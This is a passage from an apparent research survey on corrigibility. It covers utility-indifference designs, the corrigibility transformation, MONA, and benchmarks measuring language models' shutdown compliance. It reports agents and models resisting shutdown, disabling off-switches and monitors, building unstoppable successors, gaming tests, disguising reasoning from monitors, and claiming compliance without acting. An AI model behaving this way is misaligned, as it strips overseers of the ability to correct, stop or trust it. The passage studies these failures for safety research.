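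### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tries to meet all five desiderata by changing both the correction term and the model of the agent. The paper is a revision of the 2019 paper that Wentworth disputed. Holtman tests the design in a simulated car factory. A petrol car is worth 2 before people press the button and −2 afterwards, and an electric car is always worth 1. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or it can build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button either earlier or later. If it doesn't lobby, they press it after step 6.

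Without a correction term, the agent lobbied for delay. When each lobbying action could put off the press by 1.5 steps or more, nobody pressed the button during the whole 25-step run. Holtman then added this correction term at the moment of the press:

$$f(x)=V_N(x)-V_S(x).$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world just after the press. $V_N(x)$ is the normal utility that an agent pursuing $U_N$ would earn from there, and $V_S(x)$ is the shutdown utility that an agent pursuing $U_S$ would earn. The 2015 bonus averages over the cases without a press, while the new bonus starts from the state the agent actually reached, so if the agent has already lost a coin toss, the bonus reflects that loss. The new bonus also works when a press is certain, a case in which the 2015 bonus is undefined. With the new bonus, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then electric ones, and it did not lobby at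 any of the five levels of influence shown.

In the 2015 model, nothing can alter the agent's utility function. Holtman puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent can rewrite it, and the agent judges any change by the function it has now. If it changed its $U_S$ so that it would go on building petrol cars after a button press, it would score less by the original $U_S$. But $V_S(x)$ is what an agent with the original $U_S$ would have scored, so the amount subtracted stays the same and the agent's total falls. Holtman proves that if a press is possible, the agent prefers an action that keeps its $U_S$ to an otherwise identical one that changes it in a way that matters. In the simulations, the agent refused changes that would have led it to build the wrong cars and was indifferent to the rest.

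The agent will still give up this protection if offered enough. When a visitor offered it petrol cars to drop the correction term, it refused four cars and accepted six. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. Holtman warns that too large a penalty could make the agent devote a lot of resources to guarding against giant meteorites, or pay off anyone who makes a barely credible threat to alter it.

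Like the 2015 term, this one doesn't make the agent look after equipment that it needs only after a press. In one run, the agent was due to lose its ability to build electric cars at step 10 and could prevent this at step 3 by giving up one car. It did nothing, so after the press it built electric cars for three steps and then had to stop. Holtman therefore added a second term, which subtracts 10,000 at every step where $V_S(x)$ is below 5. With this term, the agent gave up the car. The term also applies inside the calculation of $V_N(x)$, so its effect doesn't depend on when the press comes, and it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

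Whether the agent disables the button depends on how doing so affects production. It left the button alone when disabling it would have cut that step's production by 1%, and disabled it when doing so would have raised production by 1%. It was indifferent when disabling the button had no effect on production. Holtman suggests making tampering require more resources. For example, a remote centre could keep sending signed messages that allow the agent to go on pursuing $U_N$, and the agent would treat silence as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to steal or crack the centre's secret key. If the transmitter broke, the agent would shut down rather than become unstoppable.

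Holtman also found that the agent can cheat by building a device that checks whether the agent's stored reward function is exactly $U_S$ and, if so, sabotages the production of electric cars. The real agent's function also contains $U_N$ and the correction term, so the device never goes off. But it would go off for the imaginary agent in $V_S(x)$, which lowers the amount subtracted after a press. In simulation, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press. A revised correction term prevents this by using an imaginary agent that pursues $U_S$ while its stored reward function stays the same.

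### The dispute over successors

Holtman also let the agent build a second assembly line, run by a subagent that makes only petrol cars. For the same price, the agent could build a subagent that obeyed its stop signal or one that ignored it. With the correction term alone, the agent was indifferent between the two. With the second term added, it built the one that obeyed. When Holtman instead reduced the correction term to 90%, the agent still built the obedient subagent but also lobbied a little for a later button press, much as Armstrong's trade-off would suggest.

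In an online discussion, Wentworth argued that the design permits successors that resist shutdown. Until the button is pressed, the agent plans as though it will pursue $U_N$ indefinitely, so it should prefer a successor that ignores the button. Wentworth also suspected that the proof that the agent protects its $U_S$ is mistaken, probably because it doesn't account for the part of the correction term that cancels $U_S$. A defender of the paper pointed to the simulated assembly lines and offered to simulate any counterexample.

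In a case Wentworth proposed, the agent makes only one choice, at the start, between a machine that makes a petrol car at every step forever and a machine that switches to electric cars when somebody presses the button.

The paper's formulas are enough to settle this case. The example assumes that ten steps remain after the button press and that later rewards are not discounted. The last column adds a machine that stops when the main agent tells it to, like Holtman's subagent.

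| | Ignores the button | Watches the button and switches | Stops on the agent's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_S$ earned after the press | −20 | 10 | 0 |
| Bonus, $V_N(x)$ | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Amount subtracted, $V_S(x)$ | −20 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The bonus is calculated for an agent that still pursues $U_N$ in a world where the button is already down. A machine that responds directly to the button switches to electric cars in that world too, which lowers the bonus, but a machine that waits for the agent's orders carries on, because an agent pursuing $U_N$ wouldn't tell it to stop. So when the agent has only the correction term, Wentworth is right about machines that respond directly to the button. Holtman's agent was indifferent only because its subagent took orders from it and both versions needed the same resources to build. If the unstoppable version had needed slightly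 fewer, the agent would have built it.

Wentworth's guess about the proof seems to be wrong, since the proof does include the cancelling term. But the proof covers only changes to the agent's own reward function, not the machines the agent builds.

The second term reverses the result. A machine that ignores the button keeps $V_S(x)$ below zero, so the agent loses 10,000 at every step. The machine that switches clears the threshold of 5 for part of the run, so the agent chooses it. The defender is right about this version, which Wentworth had been less confident about.

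However, the second term guarantees only a minimum. Suppose $V_S(x)$ would stay at 100 with obedient machinery but fall to 6 with disobedient machinery. The agent still picks the disobedient machinery if it is cheaper. The term also protects only what $U_S$ measures. Holtman gives the example of a subagent that makes petrol engines. $U_S$ counts finished cars, so neither term gives the agent a reason to make the engine line stoppable.

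For cases like this, Holtman expects a capable agent to want to keep control of its subagents anyway, because it can't be sure which of them it will need to redirect later. That is plausible where plans change often, but doubtful for a machine built to do one job permanently. The theorems cover obedience after a button press and normal work before it, but the claim about successors rests on the simulation and on this expectation. Wentworth also complained that the paper adds a new patch for each failure it finds, and the defender agreed that the patches with fixed constants were unsatisfying.

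### What people need to stay in control

Like the flattering chatbot, an agent can obey every shutdown request and still leave people worse off by affecting when they make one. Carey and Everitt therefore define a stronger property, shutdown instructability, which depends on what happens to the people as well as on what the agent does. It has three parts:

- Obedience: if somebody requests shutdown, the agent and all its subagents shut down with probability 1. This must hold under $do(\text{request})$, so it includes situations in which nobody would really have asked.
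- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than stopping it. They may also request it more often than that. The agent must make sure that the human stays vigilant.
- Caution: if the agent always shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least zero.

Suppose that letting the agent continue is worth 4 to the human in half of all cases and −10 in the other half, and that shutdown is worth 0. If the human can tell the cases apart and stops the agent in the bad ones, the human gets 2 on average. If the agent hides the difference and the human never asks it to stop, the average is −3. Now suppose the agent has taken over the electricity network, so that shutdown is worth −20. A vigilant human would leave it running even in the bad cases, since −10 is better than −20. The caution condition rules out agents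 that make themselves indispensable in this way.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, the human asks the agent to stop and it does, so the result is on average at least as good as always shutting down. Caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

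For utility indifference, the proof covers only a weak version of the property, in which the agent never disobeys a request that people actually make. It assumes that any first action that is best for $U_N$ when the button is not pressed will keep the human vigilant and leave the agent able to obey. The chatbot could violate the first condition, and the construction machinery violates the second. The proof also assumes that every instruction has some chance of arising under every policy, and that shutdown does no harm on average, whatever the agent has done.

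Causal indifference, which intervenes on the instruction, needs a weaker assumption about obedience, namely that some obedient policy exists. The objective gives the agent a reason to choose such a policy, so the agent obeys in full. But the proof must assume caution as well as vigilance.

The difference between weak and full obedience matters when people change their minds. A weakly obedient agent might disobey only requests that its owner would never make, but the owner might start making them if their values changed. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction. Non-obstruction means that people do at least as well as they would by shutting the agent down, even if their values and behaviour change, as long as they remain vigilant.

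Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that restricts the agent to policies with all three properties. However, vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and penalties for effects that are large or hard to reverse.

### Ranking the button above the task

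Designers can reward the agent directly for keeping its button working, rather than compensating it for a press, and make this reward worth more than anything it could gain from its task. Nayebi does this with five separate utilities in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper published in 2026. The paper uses a version of the off-switch game where an AI can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off.

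1. Deference ($U_1$) is 1 if the agent waits for the human and −1 if it doesn't.
2. Switch access ($U_2$) is 0 if the chance that the off switch works is the same as if the agent had done nothing, and negative if the agent has changed it.
3. Truthfulness ($U_3$) is 1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact ($U_4$) is a penalty of up to 1 for side effects, again compared with doing nothing. These include changes to the agent's own values.
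5. Usefulness ($U_5$) measures the task and lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent maximises the weighted sum $\alpha_1U_1+\dots+\alpha_5U_5$, with weights far enough apart that the safety utilities outweigh the task. For example, with $B=10$ and weights of 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, acting without permission lowers the deference term by $2\times100=200$. It also disables the switch in this game, so the switch-access term can't favour it. The most the agent could gain from the other terms is $2\times60=120$ from truthfulness, 50 from low impact and $2\times10=20$ from the task, or 190 in total, so it waits.

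Similarly, a lie loses 120 and can gain at most 70. If the mildest side effect has a penalty of 0.5, it loses $0.5\times50=25$, and the task can gain at most 20. Nayebi proves that with gaps like these, the best policy always waits for the human, preserves the switch, tells the truth and minimises side effects, and only then pursues the task.

The result tolerates some error. The three margins in the example are 10, 50 and 5. The probability that the agent acts without permission, lies or causes a side effect is at most

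$$\left(\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac1{50}+\tfrac15\right)\varepsilon=0.32\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the loss from imperfect planning plus four times the largest error in the learned utilities. If both of these are 0.02, then $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the bound is 3.2%.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps, but the conditions are very restrictive. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step ahead counts $\gamma$ times as much as a reward now. Each of the three margins must exceed

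$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5).$$

The third margin is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the required gaps make the sum in brackets more than 4.5 times $\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 0.1. The bound on failure includes the factor $1+1/\gamma+1/\gamma^2+\dots$, with one term for each step. For such a small $\gamma$, this factor exceeds 1,111 after four steps. In its published form, the theorem covers only agents that barely look ahead, and it guarantees little even for them unless the errors are tiny.

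The theorem also assumes much of what the fourth desideratum requires. Nayebi defines agent creation so that the new agent inherits all five utilities. That is a sensible rule for designers to build in, but it doesn't show that the agent would choose obedient successors if it could build other kinds. The rule might not cover the software for the construction machinery if the agent wrote it as an ordinary program.

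People also can't rely on checking every successor afterwards. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, and which no program can solve in general. Particular agents may still be easy to verify, and a check over a limited number of steps is feasible, but someone who hacks an agent could make it misbehave only after the check has ended.

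Nayebi uses Carey and Everitt's result to support the claim that people benefit on balance, but assumes that the human is vigilant instead of making the agent ensure it. The truthfulness utility helps by preventing the agent from lying to the human, but true statements can still mislead. Nayebi expects the low-impact utility to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, but the agent could still mislead people when the effects can be undone. The human also has to review every action the agent proposes, so an agent that works much faster than its overseer would spend most of its time waiting.

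## Rewarding actions as if updates had been refused

Nayebi's agent stays under control by waiting for a human at every step. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to alter almost any goal so that an agent can pursue it without waiting and still have no reason to resist correction.

Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of goal update, since switching an agent off and giving it a different goal both leave nobody pursuing its original goal. Developers may need an update because they specified the goal badly, because the agent learned a different one in training, or because they have changed their minds. The method covers only updates through channels the designers designated, so the agent can still protect itself from hackers.

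### Four changes to the goal

In Hudson's example, an agent on a small grid earns a reward for reaching a target. The direct path crosses a tile that may request shutdown, and a button away from the path disables the tile. Suppose the target is worth 24 by the direct path and 20 via the button, since later rewards count for less, and the tile requests shutdown nine times in ten. If the agent has to obey, the direct path is worth only $0.1\times24=2.4$, so it detours to push the button. If the designers instead give it a large reward for shutting down, its best strategy is to keep stepping back onto the tile until a request comes.

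The designers start by giving the agent a way to refuse updates without penalty. Every action $a$ now has a version $a_0$ that refuses any update that arrives and a version $a_1$ that accepts it. Taking the direct path and refusing updates is worth the full 24, so pushing the button would only waste time. The agent still resists shutdown, but only through this yes-or-no choice, so the designers can address that choice without having to anticipate every other way of blocking an update.

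Next, they make the agent maximize only the reward for its current step, and they set that reward equal to the agent's own prediction of the action's long-run value under the original goal. The agent still acts with foresight because the prediction covers later steps, but it has no future rewards to protect. This isn't enough by itself, because blocking an update raises the predicted long-run value and therefore the agent's current reward.

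They therefore reward each action as if the agent had refused updates, even when it accepts them, and add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. Write $Q_G(s,a_0)$ for the total reward that the agent predicts under its original goal $G$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, refuses updates and goes on pursuing $G$. The new reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[i=1],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them. With $\delta=8$, the example works out like this:

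| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse | 24 | 24 |
| Direct path, accept | 2.4 | 32 |
| Push the button first, refuse | 20 | 20 |
| Push the button first, accept | 20 | 28 |

The agent takes the direct path and accepts shutdown if the tile issues a request. Any positive $\delta$ gives the same result, since the bonus is equal on both routes. The agent earns the bonus by being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking requests. With a fixed payoff for shutdown, the agent could gain by provoking them, because it collects the payoff only if somebody presses the button.

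Like the 2015 agent, this one plans as though no update will take effect, but it doesn't manage the news. In the coin example, the mechanical arm presses the button on tails, but the agent predicts what would happen if it refused the update and carried on. Tails therefore still counts as 0, and the arm is worth 5 minus the cost of building it.

### What the proofs establish and assume

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if designated updates could not change its goal. The main theorem shows that the new goal is always corrigible and that, until the first update request, the agent performs as well on the original goal as an agent that simply pursues that goal. If updates never took effect, no other corrigible goal would lead to better performance on the original one. Hudson contrasts this with POST, which can reduce performance.

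People may also want to stop an action halfway through. Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no reason to avoid such interruptions, because the agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so nothing that happens during the action can change the reward. For the same reason, the agent can't raise its reward by tampering with the program that calculates it. Hudson also proves that, if agents have a wide enough choice of actions, a goal can give them no reason to avoid interruption only if its reward doesn't depend on an action's actual results.

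The theorems assume that the original goal does not reward the agent for keeping that goal. If the designers reward an agent for staying as it is, the transformation preserves that reward. The performance result also assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever goal the agent has. Hudson expects violations of this assumption in practice to help, since people will probably cooperate more with an agent they can correct.

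Blocking updates by other routes must also leave the agent worse off. If the button lay on the direct path and took no time to push, the agent would do equally well whether it pushed the button or left it alone. Hudson recommends building update channels so that disrupting them takes at least a little effort.

The hardest assumption to meet outside a gridworld is that refusing has no penalty. Suppose that people who see the agent refuse a shutdown request then cut its power, so that refusing on the direct path is worth 3 instead of 24. The direct path now earns at most $3+8=11$, while pushing the button first earns 28. The agent therefore pushes the button to avoid having its power cut, even though this would never happen because it would have accepted the request. The goal is still corrigible under Hudson's definition, because the agent would push the button even if designated updates had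 no effect. This is another form of Taylor's problem of the failed press. The gridworlds avoid it because nobody in them reacts to a refusal.

The agent also has its usual reasons to resist any shutdown that doesn't come through a designated channel. If the designers forget to designate the wall socket, the agent may try to stop people from unplugging it. The agent also makes bad bets, as one would expect from the impossibility proof. It would bet all its money against one cent that its goal will be the same tomorrow, because it predicts the future as if it will refuse every update.

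### Extending the method to successors

Like the 2015 agent, this agent has no reason to build machines that people can stop, and it may predict that machines people can't stop would yield more value.

Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, and every agent those create in turn. An obedient successor is then no worse for the original goal, unless obedience itself costs something. To cover that case, the designers subtract a penalty $\delta_P$ from any action that creates an agent without these properties:

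$$R_P(s,a)=Q_G(s,a)-\delta_P\cdot\mathbf{1}[a\in A_{NRC}].$$

$A_{NRC}$ is the set of such actions, and $\delta_P$ must exceed the gap between the highest and lowest values of $Q_G$. The designers then apply the original transformation to this penalised goal. In the construction example, software that ignores the button raises $U_N$ from 99.99 to 100. A penalty this large outweighs that gain, so the agent writes the obedient software.

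This works only if the designers can list the forbidden actions. Hudson assumes they can, and suggests that in the short term the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Ordinary software for cranes would not be on the list. The extension brings back some of the difficulty that the refusal option was meant to remove, because the designers again have to recognise every harmful route in advance.

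### Training small agents on the new goal

In practice, one neural network can both choose actions and predict their value. If no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so each experience improves the predictions for both. But once the agent always accepts, it no longer sees what happens when it refuses an update. Hudson also notes that a predictor rewarded for accuracy might steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. The suggested remedy is to reward each of two predictors for being more accurate than the other, so that their combined reward is the same whichever action the agent takes.

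Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. The first had a designated shutdown tile and an undesignated one, each of which shut the agent down 90% of the time. The agent could disable either tile with a button, and could also refuse shutdown by the designated one. Reaching the target gave a reward of 32. In the second gridworld, the agent collected fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent collect only ripe fruit from then on.

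Hudson compared the transformation with ordinary training, with small and large rewards for accepting updates, and with an agent that could not refuse them. The table gives acceptance rates averaged over 64 training runs for the first gridworld, with both tiles active, and over 32 runs for the second.

| Training | Shutdown accepted | Goal update accepted, plentiful fruit | Goal update accepted, scarce fruit |
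|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Small reward for updates | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Large reward for updates | 9% | 96% | 74% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 30% | 65% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 98% | 95% |

The transformed agent's 89% is close to the maximum, because the designated tile sent a request only 90% of the time. Agents that could not refuse updates still acted to prevent or delay them, so obedience alone is not enough. In the first gridworld, they disabled the designated tile in 63% of runs. In the second, when fruit was plentiful, they picked up about a third as many supervised fruits as the transformed agents and delayed the update for about ten steps instead of two.

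The comparison with large rewards is less convincing. In the first gridworld, the large-reward agents earned 128 for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the target, yet they accepted only 9% of the time. A well-trained agent would have accepted and, if no request came, stepped back onto the tile to get one. All the agents had first practised routes on which they refused shutdown, and the later training was apparently too short for the large reward to change their behaviour. The experiment shows that the transformation is easy to learn from that starting point, but not what the other rewards would produce with more training.

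### Describing the goal in a prompt

Hudson's third experiment involved no training. Three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, each received 64 programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. Hudson told them to exploit the tests and warned that another model would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected a plan to do so. Hudson varied how the goal was stated and whether the models could switch off the monitor.

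| | Pass the tests, no off switch | Pass the tests, off switch available | Transformed goal, off switch available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 92% | 87% | 92% |
| Disabled the monitor | – | 73% | 1% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16% | 17% | 0.1% |

The monitor detected nearly every exploit under all three prompts, so the attempts to disguise reasoning failed. Most of these attempts came from one model, Kimi-K2.5, which tried to disguise its reasoning on more than 40% of problems under each of the first two prompts.

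The fall from 73% to 1% is weak evidence about the transformation, because the third prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not actually to disable it, and they mostly complied. The drop in disguised reasoning is more informative, because all three prompts mentioned that disguise could help and the new goal statement did not forbid it. A model that acts as though nobody will be monitoring it has no reason to disguise its reasoning, and the method predicts this kind of indirect effect. But the prompt contained no bonus, no value predictions and no restriction to the present step, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model trained on the transformed reward would behave this way. Hudson expects training to make the behaviour more robust and leaves the test to future work.

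### Earlier counterfactual rewards

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar way of planning. In its example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent passes a user, who corrects it. The agent can also change the reward function's settings on its own.

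An ordinary agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn rewards, then collects both. An agent that judges every plan by its current reward function gains nothing from this change. However, if it foresees that the user's correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though it will keep its current goal whatever happens, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it on the way and it gathers diamonds.

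Hudson's agent plans much like the one that ends up with diamonds. Everitt and colleagues point out that the latter agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Hudson's agent, by contrast, can resist changes that come through undesignated channels. The result from Everitt and colleagues assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption could fail if people could read the agent's goal, because the agent might then change the goal to persuade them to cooperate.

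They also study the policy counterfactual described earlier, with a default policy of walking to the user and staying there. On the grid, the agent predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds and starts gathering them. This prediction determines the agent's goal, so a real update matters only as evidence about what the user would have chosen. Hudson's agent uses its prediction only to score actions under its present goal, and a real update still replaces that goal. Hudson's approach leaves people more control, but the agent does nothing to prepare for an update it can see coming.

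### Human approval in place of the agent's prediction

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also train an agent to care only about the present step, but the foresight comes from a human overseer. (MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.) For each action, the agent receives

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. They prove that the agent has an incentive to control the current state and the current rewards, but not later ones. It follows that the agent gains nothing by preventing a later shutdown, unless the overseer approves of the steps that prevent it.

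MONA is meant to stop agents from learning plans that exploit a flawed reward over several steps. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its code scored well but failed better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent received the same rewards, but the reward for the code did not influence how it learned to write tests. Its measured score was lower, but its code did better on the held-back tests.

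In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey the nationality in a way the monitor missed, and the MONA agent did not.

MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of the summary with the score a second, fixed model earned by using that summary. The agent learned to convey nationality to that model too. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not how it turned out.

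Hudson's reward lacks this protection, because the agent learns its predictions from the rewards its actions actually receive. If the original goal rewards a harmful plan with several steps, the first step has a high predicted value and the transformed goal rewards it too. But the agent can also learn good plans that no human would have thought of, which a MONA agent would find difficult. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Unlike MONA, which is meant to prevent bad plans, the corrigibility transformation is meant to ensure that people can step in after one has begun.

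Good approval is also hard to produce. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), agents that learned from a trained model of approval pursued their task too weakly. The paper does not settle whether longer training would fix this or bring the exploits back.

### How often language models comply

Judging whether methods like these improve on ordinary training requires knowing how today's language models respond to shutdown. *ShutdownMod*, which Thornley helped develop, turns a recording of an agent at work into a test. A program inserts a shutdown request partway through the recording, and the model can stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature that shows whether the request is genuine. The researchers tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, in about 63,000 tests.

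The models postponed, refused or carried on working in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (a set of software bugs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). These figures slightly overstate compliance because in another 6% of Terminal-Bench responses, the models neither stopped nor were counted as resisting.

The table gives non-compliance rates and the number of times each model stopped for a fake request that the researchers hid in a file or query result.

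| Model | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
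| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be caution about who sent the request. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5's rate of non-compliance fell from 23% to zero with the signature check, although in about 6% of its responses to signed requests it neither stopped nor was counted as resisting. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely resisted, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests. Hudson's method assumes that an agent can recognise a designated channel, and these results suggest that designers will have to build in that ability.

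On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the signature was valid, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain every case. The most common stated reason there, at 26%, was that the task came first. In another 19%, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in situations designed to pressure the model. They ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves the model to decide something about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or hand its work to a replacement. They counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the model's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. This happened in 26% of runs overall, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 43%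 of those cases, the model appeared to comply in conversation but, according to the record of its actions, never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

Gemini 3.1 Pro thus had the highest rate in one study and one of the lowest in the other. The studies measure different things, since Zhang and colleagues also count arguing and stalling, and their scenarios often leave the decision to the model. But the contrast shows that a single rate can't describe a model's general attitude to shutdown.

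### What the rates can say about an objective

An agent can comply with every request and still have an objective that favours resistance. The agent from the first section with a shutdown payoff of 0 shuts down whenever somebody presses the button, but it disables the button beforehand if it can. It would get a perfect score on *ShutdownMod* because the request always arrives there. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and add that their tests cover only goals stated in the prompt, not goals a model may have picked up in training.

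Non-compliance is just as hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and concludes that they can't show whether models were strategically staying on to reach a goal or the scenario triggered simpler behaviour. Explanations of the shutdown also have inconsistent effects. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a threat of deletion with a restriction, the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the intended outcome fell from 24% to 12%. But Thorstad reports that in the follow-up to the maths-problem experiment, models stopped resisting when researchers told them they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

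A better test of an objective would vary what the agent gains by continuing and what it must give up to influence the request. An agent with a fixed reward for shutdown should start interfering when the gain is large enough, but one with Hudson's transformed goal should never give up anything to block a designated update, however large the gain.

*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) tests models with explicit payoffs that conflict with a user's instruction. A model has 15 turns in which to take marshmallows or wait. In one version, waiting to the end yields 2 and taking yields 1, and the user orders the model to take. In the other, taking immediately yields 15 and waiting yields 3, and the user orders it to wait. Seven of the twelve models mostly obeyed both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini chose the higher payoff almost every time, although Opus 4.6 often described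 the order to wait as a test or a manipulation. One small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, appeared to disobey the order to wait in 13 of 20 trials, but it had waited 14 turns and mistaken the last turn for the end of the session.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused every order to take and obeyed every order to wait. Bühler and colleagues conclude that people can stop these two models but can't exploit them. That may be right, but both models waited in all 40 trials, so a habit of waiting would have produced the same result.

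## Deference from uncertainty about what the human wants

Hudson's agent accepts an update without learning anything from it. An agent might instead take a press of the off switch as a sign that it was about to do something people don't want, and prefer to stop for that reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent like this, which tries to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. Thorstad uses the same idea when he treats a request to stop as evidence that carrying on would be harmful.

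### A press as evidence

The game has a robot, a human and one possible action. As in Nayebi's version, the robot can act immediately (for example, after disabling its off switch), switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human's decision. The human knows the action's value, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.6\times10-0.4\times8=2.8$. If the robot defers to a human who judges perfectly, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of $0.6\times10=6$. Because deferring is worth more, the robot leaves its off switch alone and waits for the human to decide.

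Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who judges perfectly is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This holds even if the robot is very confident, because a perfect judge can only remove mistakes.

The robot has a reason to wait for the human only if the human's decision to press the off switch depends on how much the action is worth. If lightning switched the robot off half of the time instead, waiting would be worth $0.5\times2.8=1.4$, less than the 2.8 expected from acting at once, so the robot would act at once.

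### How much human error the robot tolerates

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6\,(1-e)\times10-0.4\,e\times8=6-9.2\,e.$$

This beats 2.8 only if $e$ is below $3.2/9.2$, or about 0.35. The limit depends heavily on how confident the robot is:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer | Robot defers if $e$ is below | Otherwise it |
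|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.4 | $2-8.4e$ | 0.24 | switches itself off |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | $6-9.2e$ | 0.35 | acts |
| 0.95 | 9.1 | $9.5-9.9e$ | 0.04 | acts |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | $9.99-9.998e$ | 0.0008 | acts |

When the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, deferring to a perfect judge would raise its expected payoff by only $0.05\times8=0.4$. A human who blocks one in ten good actions would reduce the payoff by more than that. When the robot is 99.9% sure, deferring lowers its expected payoff even if the human blocks only one good action in a thousand.

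Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'(U)$ the rate at which this probability rises with $U$. The robot's gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction}),$$

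where a correction means that the human overrules the robot's own best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were as random as lightning. The first term is what it gains because they aren't.

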